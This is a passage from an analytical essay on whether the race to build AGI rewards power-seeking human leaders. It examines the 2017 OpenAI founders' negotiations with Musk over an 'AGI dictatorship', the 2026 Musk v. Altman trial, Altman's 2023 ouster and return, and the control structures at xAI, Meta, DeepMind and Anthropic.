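Anthropic, which presents itself as more careful than its rivals, is a harder case for the argument, because it had no such advantage. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), cited one unnamed source who said the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The figure is unaudited, but Anthropic would not be a commercial failure even if its true revenue were much lower. Its reputation for caution may have helped, since banks and hospitals have good reasons to buy from a supplier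 that seems careful.

Defenders of the argument can reply that Anthropic is cautious only compared with other companies in the race. Its founders made a bold choice when they gave up good jobs to compete with a much larger rival at building a technology they considered dangerous. That seems right, but if every company in the race counts as bold, boldness can't explain which one wins, though it may explain which companies enter.

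Boldness is not enough to succeed. Musk's xAI ended up with spare computing capacity that its new owner rents to rivals, and many other bold companies presumably failed before anyone outside the industry had heard of them. To know whether boldness improves the odds, we would have to count those failures as well as successes like ChatGPT. We would also have to decide who was bold before we knew who had succeeded, because knowing the outcome of a gamble can easily affect whether we call it visionary or reckless.

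The market also hasn't been winner-take-all so far. Four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all remained among the leading developers. Having several winners lowers the bar for success, which sharply reduces the advantage of boldness in the table of cautious and bold founders. AGI could still be winner-take-all if the first company to build it gained a lead that nobody could close. But the companies competing to build it would be those that had survived the present market, which has had room for a company that promotes itself as cautious.

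### Business risk and risk to the public

Even a contest that strongly favoured business risk would select for dangerous leaders only if people who take risks with their companies are also more likely to take risks with everyone else's safety. In the earlier example of 80 cautious and 20 bold founders, the bold founders account for 71% of the breakthroughs. If 30% of each group would be careless with the public, careless founders account for 30% of the breakthroughs, the same as their share of the entrants. If instead 60% of the bold founders and 20% of the cautious ones are careless, careless founders make up 28% of the entrants but account for 49% of the breakthroughs.

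Business risk and risk to the public often don't go together. OpenAI's early spending on large models could have lost its backers a fortune, but a useless model would have harmed nobody else. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's single-product laboratory, takes a large business risk partly for the sake of safety, because it may run out of money before it has anything to sell.

A decision sometimes raises the risk to the public while lowering the risk to the company. Skipping a month of safety tests, for example, makes public harm more likely but may reduce the chance that a competitor releases a better model first. A chief executive who is desperate not to lose the company might skip the tests, while one willing to bet the company on being right might wait. A race that selected only for willingness to take business risks could then favour the executive who is more careful about safety.

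There is little direct evidence about how chief executives treat a small chance of an enormous loss, the kind of risk that worries people about AGI. In *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, List and Mason offered chief executives and undergraduates gambles with a small probability of a high loss. Both groups often departed from the standard economic theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. The chief executives became more averse to risk as the extreme outcomes became more likely. So people who run companies, though generally bolder than the public, can still be wary of rare disasters, at least in laboratory gambles, which don't put strangers' lives at stake.

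Overconfidence probably explains better than risk tolerance why a leader who risks a product failing would also risk it hurting people. A leader who trusts his own judgement too much will tend to underrate both dangers. If Goel and Thakor are right that overconfident chief executives spend too little on information, he may also see little point in paying for tests that could prove him wrong. Boris, the hypothetical chief executive who thinks his safety team always worries too much, fits this description. Anna, who believes her team's estimate and accepts the risk, might still pay for the best tests available to learn how large the risk is.

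Accidents and penalties could reduce the advantage of careless leaders, as they do in the version of the example where half of the bold successes collapse. They do this for products such as cars and medicines, because a company that hurts its customers can lose a lawsuit or its licence while more careful competitors stay in business. They would be less effective for AGI if the first serious accident is also the worst, because the careless company would already have won by then and there might be no careful competitor left to replace it.

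## What did OpenAI's founders mean by an "AGI dictatorship"?

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote of an "AGI dictatorship" in an email to Elon Musk and Sam Altman on 20 September 2017, while the four were negotiating control of OpenAI. They didn't define the phrase, but they plainly meant rule by a person rather than rule by the AGI itself. They feared that one person could control the company that built AGI, and that AGI would then make that person too powerful to remove.

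The negotiation is unusually good evidence about power-seeking because the founders discussed one another's motives in private, years before any of them had a lawsuit to win. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their messages, though OpenAI selected the ones that came from its blog.

### From spreading AI to owning it

The founders first worried about DeepMind. When Musk complained in 2016 about its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, he could have meant a single all-powerful AI or person. By 2017 Sutskever and Brockman took him to mean a person, writing that they shared his concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Musk gave no evidence in his 2016 message that Hassabis wanted to do this.

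Their first remedy was to spread the technology widely. In his draft of OpenAI's launch announcement, Musk promised to distribute AI as broadly as possible so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Altman kept the idea in his shorter version. When a Wired fact checker asked about it in March 2016, Brockman explained to Musk that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

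Publishing AI research spreads power widely only if many people can afford the computing hardware needed to use it. In 2017, the founders found out how much that hardware would cost.

In June, Sutskever told Musk that researchers had learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he wrote that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000. The 5,000 would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run for a year. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*), and Sutskever's upper limit was more than 250 times that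 amount.

Donors were unlikely to give billions, but investors might provide them in return for a share of the profits. After a meeting with Musk on 13 July, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Eight days later Musk sent them an article about China's plans for AI. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018, doing research and making hardware, and later a government project, for which he gave the date as "??". On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk told the others that this was the "triggering event" for the next step.

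A non-profit has no owners, so the founders had never had to decide who owned OpenAI. A company has shares, which usually carry votes, so forming one meant deciding who would own AGI if they succeeded. They had to negotiate this with Elon Musk, whose money they were relying on.

### What Musk asked for

In late August, Sutskever and Brockman discussed their worries with Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. She turned the conversation into seven questions for Musk. She described only one point as non-negotiable, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

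Musk kept negotiating anyway. In December 2024, while Musk was suing it, OpenAI (2024) wrote that he had wanted a majority of the shares, absolute control, and the post of chief executive. According to a text message of 4 September 2017, Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60%. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis and the email archive attributes it to Brockman, so either way it is a second-hand report of Musk's position. OpenAI also says Musk told a call that he didn't care about equity personally and just needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

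In an email to Sutskever on 13 September, Musk proposed that he have the right to appoint four directors and that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited to join the board was truly against the founders, the founders "should probably lose".

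The two sides' terms were closer than the word "dictatorship" suggests. The table compares Musk's with those Zilis thought would satisfy Sutskever and Brockman.

| | What Zilis thought would satisfy them, late August | What Musk sought, September |
|---|---|---|
| Control at first | Nearly full control for Musk if he worked 5–10 hours a week, with an override for extreme cases | Control of the board, through four of the first seven seats |
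| Control later | A binding guarantee that he would have only minority control after two or three years | An expectation that his share of the votes would fall to 25% |
| Shares | For Sutskever and Brockman, slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake each | 50–60% for Musk |

Both sides accepted that Musk would be in charge at the beginning, but they disagreed about whether he would have to give up control later. Under his plan for the board, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore block an expansion, and Musk would have appointed four, so his majority would have ended only if he allowed it. The same rule applied to removing directors, which would have protected his appointees.

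The shares could also have let him regain control. In their text messages, Brockman and Zilis wondered when, if ever, the company would switch to a traditional board. Shareholders normally elect such a board, so someone with more than half the votes could choose its members.

This might be reading too much into an email that Musk sent after midnight. He wrote that he was "super tired" and didn't want to overcomplicate things, and he may not have noticed how the rule would protect him. He also thought it hardly mattered, because in his experience good boards were reasonable and almost never had disputes that were decided by a single vote. But six years later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Two days after the email, Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as the proposed new structure.

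### The email of 20 September 2017

Sutskever sent the email, titled "Honest Thoughts", for himself and Brockman. They had been considering their final commitment the day before. They still wanted to work with Musk so much that they offered to give up their equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they would not accept a structure that gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

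Part of their case was about Musk. He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but his behaviour in the negotiation convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he told them he hated being chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They expected him to keep control as the company got closer to AGI, even though he intended at the time to give it up.

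Musk had apparently argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would be much more important than any individual once it was on track to AGI. A threat to resign can restrain the owner of a small laboratory that depends on a few scientists. It would restrain him much less if the laboratory had thousands of staff, and hardly at all if its AI could do the scientists' work.

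The rest of their case would apply to anyone. Musk feared that Hassabis could become a dictator, so they argued that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could design one that avoided this. The argument holds even if Musk was not power-hungry and was no worse than Hassabis. It is also a good answer to founders who say "better us than them", because even a trustworthy person with absolute control can change his mind, and someone else will eventually inherit that control.

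If Musk's character was the problem, OpenAI needed a different leader, but if the structure was the problem, replacing Musk with Altman on the same terms would have solved nothing. The selection argument depends on the claim about character, for which the evidence is weaker. Musk was bargaining over a company that he was expected to finance, and people who put up most of the money often ask for control. Sutskever testified that Musk wanted control because he felt his other businesses had suffered when he had less of it, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026). Wanting control for that reason still counts as power-seeking, but it differs from enjoying being obeyed, because a man who thinks companies fail without him might give up control if someone showed him that the company would do well anyway.

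The email also questioned Altman's motives. Sutskever and Brockman praised him for counterbalancing Musk, and for refusing to give way on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore the issue. But they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. He too wanted to be chief executive, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Altman said at the trial that he had been considering a run for governor of California at the time of the email.

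This suspicion was milder than the one about Musk, because nobody had seen Altman demand unusual powers. But it was harder for him to answer, because no contract could have shown them what he really wanted. Musk could have resolved much of their suspicion of him by signing a binding limit on his control.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticised themselves for not pushing on the question of control. They said they hadn't because they expected their shares to pay off in two or three years and thought their equity was good enough. If Musk had owned 50–60% of the company and each of them slightly more than a tenth of that, each would have held at least 5% or 6%. The people best placed to object to one-man control therefore had a financial reason to keep quiet, and by their own account they nearly did. A leader who wants control may not have to outmanoeuvre colleagues who expect to get rich under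 him.

### Musk's reply and departure

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He wrote that Sutskever and Brockman could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, but that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" for giving them free money to create a start-up. He also withdrew his earlier offer. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

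Zilis told Musk on 22 September that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, found some of their behaviour childish, and wanted ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. By then, all four founders had expressed distrust of at least one of the others.

Musk's ultimatum is some evidence that he didn't want control for its own sake, because he was offering to keep funding an organisation in which he would own nothing. But he was still its co-chair and most important donor, so he would have kept a lot of influence.

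The non-profit still needed money. In January 2018 the founders considered and dropped a plan to raise it by selling a cryptocurrency. On 31 January, Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested to Musk that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as its "cash cow". Musk passed this on to Sutskever and Brockman and called Tesla the only path that could even hope to compete with Google, though he thought the chance of success was small even then.

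According to OpenAI, the merger would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately, but its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI could not have made sure Tesla acted on OpenAI's mission, since Tesla fundamentally has to sell cars (Geo News, *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker*, 2026). Sutskever and Brockman had made a similar objection in their September email, when the idea was for Tesla to buy the chip company Cerebras.

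Musk ran Tesla, so the merger would have given him control of OpenAI after all. But it would also have provided the money everyone involved agreed OpenAI needed, so we can infer little from the proposal about whether he wanted the control or the money more.

Musk resigned from OpenAI in February 2018. The reason he gave, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), was that Tesla was working on AI too, so his two positions conflicted. OpenAI says that he encouraged the staff at a farewell meeting to pursue their own plan for raising billions. In December 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of mattering alongside DeepMind and Google at 0%, "not 1%", without a dramatic change. Three months later, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, controlled by the non-profit, with a cap on investors' returns. Its chief executive was Altman, the other founder who had wanted the title.

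### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity" by creating the for-profit business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and much of the testimony was about 2017.

Altman told the jury that Musk at one point asked for 90% of the equity and later lowered his demand, but always insisted on a majority. The 50–60% in the text message would fit a later stage of the same negotiation. Altman also said Musk had told them he would only work on companies he totally controlled. In what Altman called a "hair-raising" moment, Musk's co-founders asked him what would happen to OpenAI if he died, and he replied that he hadn't thought about it much but that control might pass to his children.

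The story illustrates the structural argument in the 2017 email better than the email itself does. Even someone who trusted Musk completely would also have had to trust his heirs, and nobody in the negotiation had considered whether they would be good at governing AGI. But the story isn't evidence that Musk planned to found a dynasty, because by Altman's own account, Musk was answering a question he hadn't thought about.

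Altman's testimony also bears on whether Musk would have given up control later. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman described Musk as wanting "total control" at the start and promising to reduce it over time. According to The Irish Times, Altman said that Musk refused to commit in writing to a limit on his long-term control. If that is true, the loophole in the plan for the board was probably not just the result of tired, late-night writing. But Altman was a defendant, and Musk's lawyers spent part of the same day questioning his honesty.

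Altman doubted Musk's promise because he had worked with many start-ups and, in his experience, founders rarely gave up power over a company that was doing well. That reasoning applies just as well to Altman, whose own company was worth $852 billion by the time he said this. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made much the same point when he suggested that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive and read him the passage of the 2017 email that asked why the title was so important to Altman.

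Musk had testified earlier that an untrustworthy person in charge of AI would be a very big danger to the whole world. The two men were now accusing each other of what they had both feared from Hassabis.

Other evidence suggests that Musk's interest in controlling OpenAI outlasted his departure. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that a group led by xAI made a formal offer to take over the company in February 2025, six months after Musk sued. Gold and Delouya report that the exhibits included text messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed possibly buying OpenAI together. The bid could also have been a way to inconvenience a competitor, which is how OpenAI's lawyers described the lawsuit.

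### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, CBS News reported in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said he had understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct he was suing over by 2021.

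The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's (2026) account of the verdict form. So neither they nor Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. In an earlier ruling, she had called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, and had seen evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Even a decision on the merits wouldn't have settled who wanted to control AGI, because the claims were about charitable promises and money.

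Musk said he would appeal. A party normally can't appeal until the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), which follows the case into August, reports that she had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. The appeal xAI filed in July, covered by MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), is in a different case.

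### Refusing Musk didn't take him out of the race

Musk's failure to win control of OpenAI in 2017 is a clear counterexample to the selection argument's claim about keeping control. If the people who want control most tend to get it, he should have succeeded. He made the largest documented demand for control and had most of the money, and his colleagues badly wanted to keep him. They still refused, and he left within five months.

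But after leaving OpenAI, Musk founded xAI in 2023, where he didn't need the agreement of Sutskever, Brockman or Altman. Colleagues can keep someone from controlling their company, but if he is rich enough, he can start a competitor and share control with nobody. This kind of screening therefore works worst on the richest people. It may also sort leaders by temperament, as those who can't bear to share control end up in companies where they don't have to.

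Altman, who stayed at OpenAI, is harder to judge. He resisted Musk's terms in 2017, but he could have done so either because he thought nobody should control AGI or because he wanted to control it himself. His later response to limits on his own power is better evidence of his motive.

### Fear as a reason to race

Musk wanted OpenAI to compete with DeepMind because he feared what DeepMind would do if it won. To compete, OpenAI needed computing power, and to get that it needed money from investors. The investors needed a company to invest in, and someone had to run it. Each step was fairly sensible, and together they led to a structure that two of the founders thought could make Musk a dictator.

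Fear of a rival can lead a careful person to hurry, even if she has no wish for power. For example, suppose a founder values a good outcome under her own company at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. If she works carefully, she has a 30% chance of building AGI first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if she does. Hurrying raises those chances to 40% and 20%. For simplicity, suppose her choice doesn't affect how safely her rival works.

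| How she values a rival's victory | Expected value if she is careful | Expected value if she hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 80, because the rival would do nearly as well | 83 | 80 |
| 20, because the rival might become a dictator | 41 | 44 |

Her attitude to risk is the same in both rows. She hurries in the second row because she thinks worse of her rival, and she would hurry even if she were wrong about him. With these numbers, hurrying is the better choice if she values the rival's victory at less than 50.

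The founders knew this could happen. In his reply to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race. In the same email he proposed building custom AI chips and a massive data centre within three years, and growing from 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020.

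A joint project with binding limits on every participant would have suited a founder who feared a dictatorship, but not one who wanted to be the dictator. The closest the founders came to such a joint project in these emails was Brockman's "government project", for which he never gave a date.

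## Who kept control after later leadership disputes at AI companies?

Elon Musk's defeat at OpenAI in 2017 counts against the selection argument's fourth step, that leaders who badly want control are good at keeping it. A few later disputes at AI companies also bear on this step, but they are hard to interpret because the winner usually also had better legal rights, more money or more popular support.

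### What control costs a founder

A founder who wants to build a large company needs money, staff and advice, and the people who supply them often want shares and board seats in return. She can refuse and keep control of a small company, or accept and risk losing her job. Wasserman (2017) tested this trade-off in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, using data from 6,130 young American technology and life-science companies that answered a survey between 2005 and 2012.

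Wasserman gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if the founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. A founder was still chief executive in 49% of the companies, but insiders controlled the board in only 21%. He then compared each company's points with the value investors had put on it when it last raised money.

Each point of founder control went with a valuation 15–18% lower. Wasserman gives the range as 17.1–22.0%, but his regression results imply that these figures are how much more a company was worth without the control. For example, a company worth 17.1% more without it is worth 14.6% less with it. By the same results, when a founder ran both the company and its board, the company was worth 27–33% less than a comparable one whose founders had given up both.

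About half of the companies answered the survey more than once, so Wasserman could compare the same company before and after its founder gave up some control. The pattern therefore can't be explained only by founders keeping control of companies that were weak from the start. But the comparison doesn't show that giving up control raises a company's value, because when a product starts to sell, investors will pay more for shares and also ask for board seats. Founder control made no significant difference to value in companies up to two years old.

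At his first company, Wily Technology, Lew Cirne gave investors three of the five board seats. The board replaced him with a professional chief executive, who led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne admitted that he could never have done that himself, but he regretted the decisions that led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could, kept control of the board and stayed chief executive.

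In ordinary business, competition seems to work against founders who insist on control, because their companies tend to be worth less. But Wasserman observed founders' behaviour rather than their motives, and some may have kept control only because no good investor made them an offer. He also points out that outside investors can push a company to "swing for the fences", so a founder who refuses their money may be reducing the company's risk. A race for capital could therefore favour founders who accept large risks while removing those who are unwilling to share power, though the selection argument usually treats these as the same people.

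The typical company in the survey had 26 employees and had raised $7 million, while frontier AI companies raise billions. This difference should make it harder for AI founders to keep control, although Wasserman found the trade-off no stronger in industries that need a lot of capital.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders could have stayed independent in 2014, but they sold the company to Google, which had computing power and cash, and tried to keep control of what mattered most to them. According to 9to5Google, citing a report in the magazine 1843, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind built. All three founders were rumoured to sit on the board, though DeepMind declined to name its members.

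DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking legal independence from Google, without success. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to speed up its response to ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis ran the merged lab, so he ended up with less independence but far more resources, which is roughly the trade-off Wasserman describes.

After Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis in August 2026, several engineers told Nolan they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

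DeepMind's founders cared about who would control AGI and pursued the question for most of a decade. Google's chief executive didn't need to care more than they did, because Google owned the company and could refuse to let it go. The case counts against the fourth step, at least in its simple form.

It is also unclear whether DeepMind's founders were seeking power. They may have wanted to keep a large corporation from controlling AGI, or to control it themselves. An ethics board that included all three of them would have served either purpose. DeepMind still describes AGI as an ambition, so nobody has yet had reason to enforce the promise.

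### The split that produced Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to pursue their own view of how to develop AI safely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* dates the departure to 2020, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* dates it to 2021. Their leader, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president for research. He had written most of its charter, which commits OpenAI to developing powerful AI safely, but Sam Altman ran the company.

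Altman stayed and the people who disagreed with him left, as the fourth step predicts if he was keener on control. But Anthropic's founders didn't give up on control when they left. The filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions. No group of OpenAI's staff could have hoped for that much control in 2020. People may leave after a dispute because they don't want power, or because they see it will be easier to get elsewhere.

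The same filing offers an unusual way to separate the desire for control from the desire for money. Each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that their votes come from a special share with no financial value, so they could give away 98% of their holdings and keep the same voting power.

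The remaining fifth would still be worth roughly $4 billion to each of them at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected. But the pledge does suggest that control matters to them independently of money. That is power-seeking by the definition used here, even if they want the power only to protect Anthropic's mission. The filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of that mission, but they were poorly placed to judge this impartially.

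### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). This is the best evidence for the fourth step, because Altman won despite having the weaker legal position.

OpenAI's directors had the right to fire Altman. Under a structure he had helped design, they had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them. But TIME reported that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressed for his return. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter.

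In 2017 Musk argued that his OpenAI colleagues' ability to leave would protect them from him. In 2023 the staff's threat to leave was decisive, but they used it to bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman, and force out board members who supervised him.

Altman may have won because he wanted power more than the directors did. They agreed to go, although they could have kept their seats and run whatever was left of OpenAI. Altman could have accepted Microsoft's offer of a job instead of returning to OpenAI. But his strong alliances with staff and investors may also explain the outcome, since alliance-building was the behaviour most closely associated with power at work in the research by Anderson and colleagues.

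However, Altman's supporters had their own reasons to want him back. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion, and many of its staff held equity. Suppose an employee has shares worth $1 million and expects them to fall to $200,000 if Altman stays out. Refusing to sign would cost her $800,000 if her signature decided the matter, and otherwise would affect only how her colleagues treat her. She might sign even if she thinks the board is probably right. Others probably signed because they admired Altman, or because the board had given them only a vague explanation.

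With that backing, even a chief executive with a modest appetite for power could have returned, since he only had to agree. His return is better evidence of how much other people stood to lose from his departure than of how much he wanted to stay. The directors' resignation is ambiguous as well, because even power-hungry directors would have had little reason to keep control of a laboratory without researchers.

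The board's concerns remain contested. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. If the dispute was about candour and not about the pace or safety of OpenAI's work, it is weak evidence about whether cautious people lose such disputes. It is still relevant to oversight, because a board that can legally dismiss a chief executive may be unable to do so in practice once thousands of people's savings depend on him, or once they believe that they do.

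### The founders who left xAI

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, all of whom have left. Six had left by 10 February 2026, when Jimmy Ba announced his resignation, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026). The other five left within the next seven weeks. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk's xAI founding team fully exits* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported on 29 March that Ross Nordeen, the last of them, had left.

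There is little sign that any of the departing xAI co-founders challenged Musk for control. Greg Yang left because he had Lyme disease. Ba wrote warmly about the team, and Tony Wu, who led its work on reasoning, said it was time for his next chapter. The Tech Portal attributes the later departures mainly to reorganisation after SpaceX bought xAI. Musk said the company's growth had "required parting ways with some people", so he may have pushed some of them out. Departing staff who hold shares or hope to work in the industry again also have good reasons to be polite.

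xAI is weak evidence about who wins disputes, but it illustrates how little a secure owner needs his colleagues' consent. OpenAI's directors gave in when most of the staff threatened to leave. At xAI, all of Musk's co-founders left, but he stayed in charge, said the company had been badly structured from the start, and began rebuilding it.

The loss may still have hurt xAI in the race. If good researchers prefer to work for somebody who shares authority, a leader who won't share it could keep control while the company falls behind. In that case the argument's third and fourth steps work against each other, as they do in Wasserman's data.

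### Votes, boards and trusts

Many technology founders avoid such disputes by giving themselves shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, she can outvote all the other shareholders combined while owning just over 9% of the company. Out of every 100 shares, her 9.1 would carry 91 votes and the other 90.9 would carry 90.9.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has shares that carry ten votes each. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reported that Musk held roughly 85% of the votes before the company's listing in 2026, while Fortune (2026) reported that the new structure would give him 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. Either share of the votes is much larger than the 50–60% of OpenAI that his co-founders refused to give him in 2017.

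SpaceX also protects Musk from being dismissed by its board. According to *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026), only the holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. In most companies with a controlling founder, the board can still dismiss the founder, who then has to use his votes to replace the board. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that SpaceX's provision is not common. Under it, the board could not suddenly dismiss Musk as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

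These rights have no time limit either. Under the terms SpaceX filed, shares lose their extra votes only when someone transfers them. In a letter, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) urged SpaceX to return to one vote per share within seven years of listing unless shareholders of each class agreed to an extension.

Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta is older and more conventional. Before Facebook listed in 2012, it gave several early holders shares with extra votes, and the voting power became concentrated as early investors sold theirs. Zuckerberg's votes could protect his job from shareholders. Activist shareholders have tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times.

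When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, by contrast, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company. Altman has no controlling block of votes, so on paper he is among the easiest of these leaders to dismiss. Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive after his dismissal, reportedly arranged for her vote on the board of her own company, Thinking Machines, to outweigh those of all the other directors combined.

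| Company | Who could remove its leader | Has a dispute tested this? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Holders of the ten-vote shares, chiefly Musk himself | No |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Activists have challenged Meta's policies, but not seriously threatened his job |
| OpenAI | Directors whom the non-profit foundation appoints | Not since 2025; the earlier board dismissed Altman but couldn't keep him out |
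| Anthropic | The board, most of whose members an independent trust elects | No |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Yes; the founders failed to win independence |
| Thinking Machines | The board, on which Murati reportedly has a majority of the votes | No known attempt |

Only the arrangements at OpenAI and DeepMind have faced a serious fight over control. The strongest protections against losing control are untested, partly because people see no point in organising a challenge that one man can veto.

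Such protections are also becoming normal outside AI. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. AI founders' voting rights are therefore weak evidence that the race to AGI attracts people who want unusual control.

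Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That fits poorly with Wasserman's finding that founders who keep control tend to have less valuable companies. The most likely explanation is bargaining power. A founder with an ordinary start-up has to give up control to get money, whereas investors will accept almost any terms from a founder whose company is in high demand. If so, AI founders may keep control because their companies are successful, and wanting control more than other founders do may add little.

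### Could Anthropic's trust dismiss its chief executive?

Anthropic's structure is meant to give its founders control and also to limit it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which lets them choose who fills the other seats. In November 2026 the founders' bloc was Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

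Compared with Musk, Amodei has little personal power. Any four of the seven founders can direct the group's votes, so he and his sister need two allies. If no majority agrees, the founders' votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, so outside investors decide. The founders lose their share of the vote if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. This arrangement is much closer than SpaceX's to what Sutskever and Brockman asked for in 2017, a structure in which no single person could become a dictator. But the seven have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and the voting rules won't restrain any of them unless they disagree.

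The trust is the main outside check. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can elect directors willing to do so and remove directors who aren't. The founders couldn't vote out the directors the trust elects.

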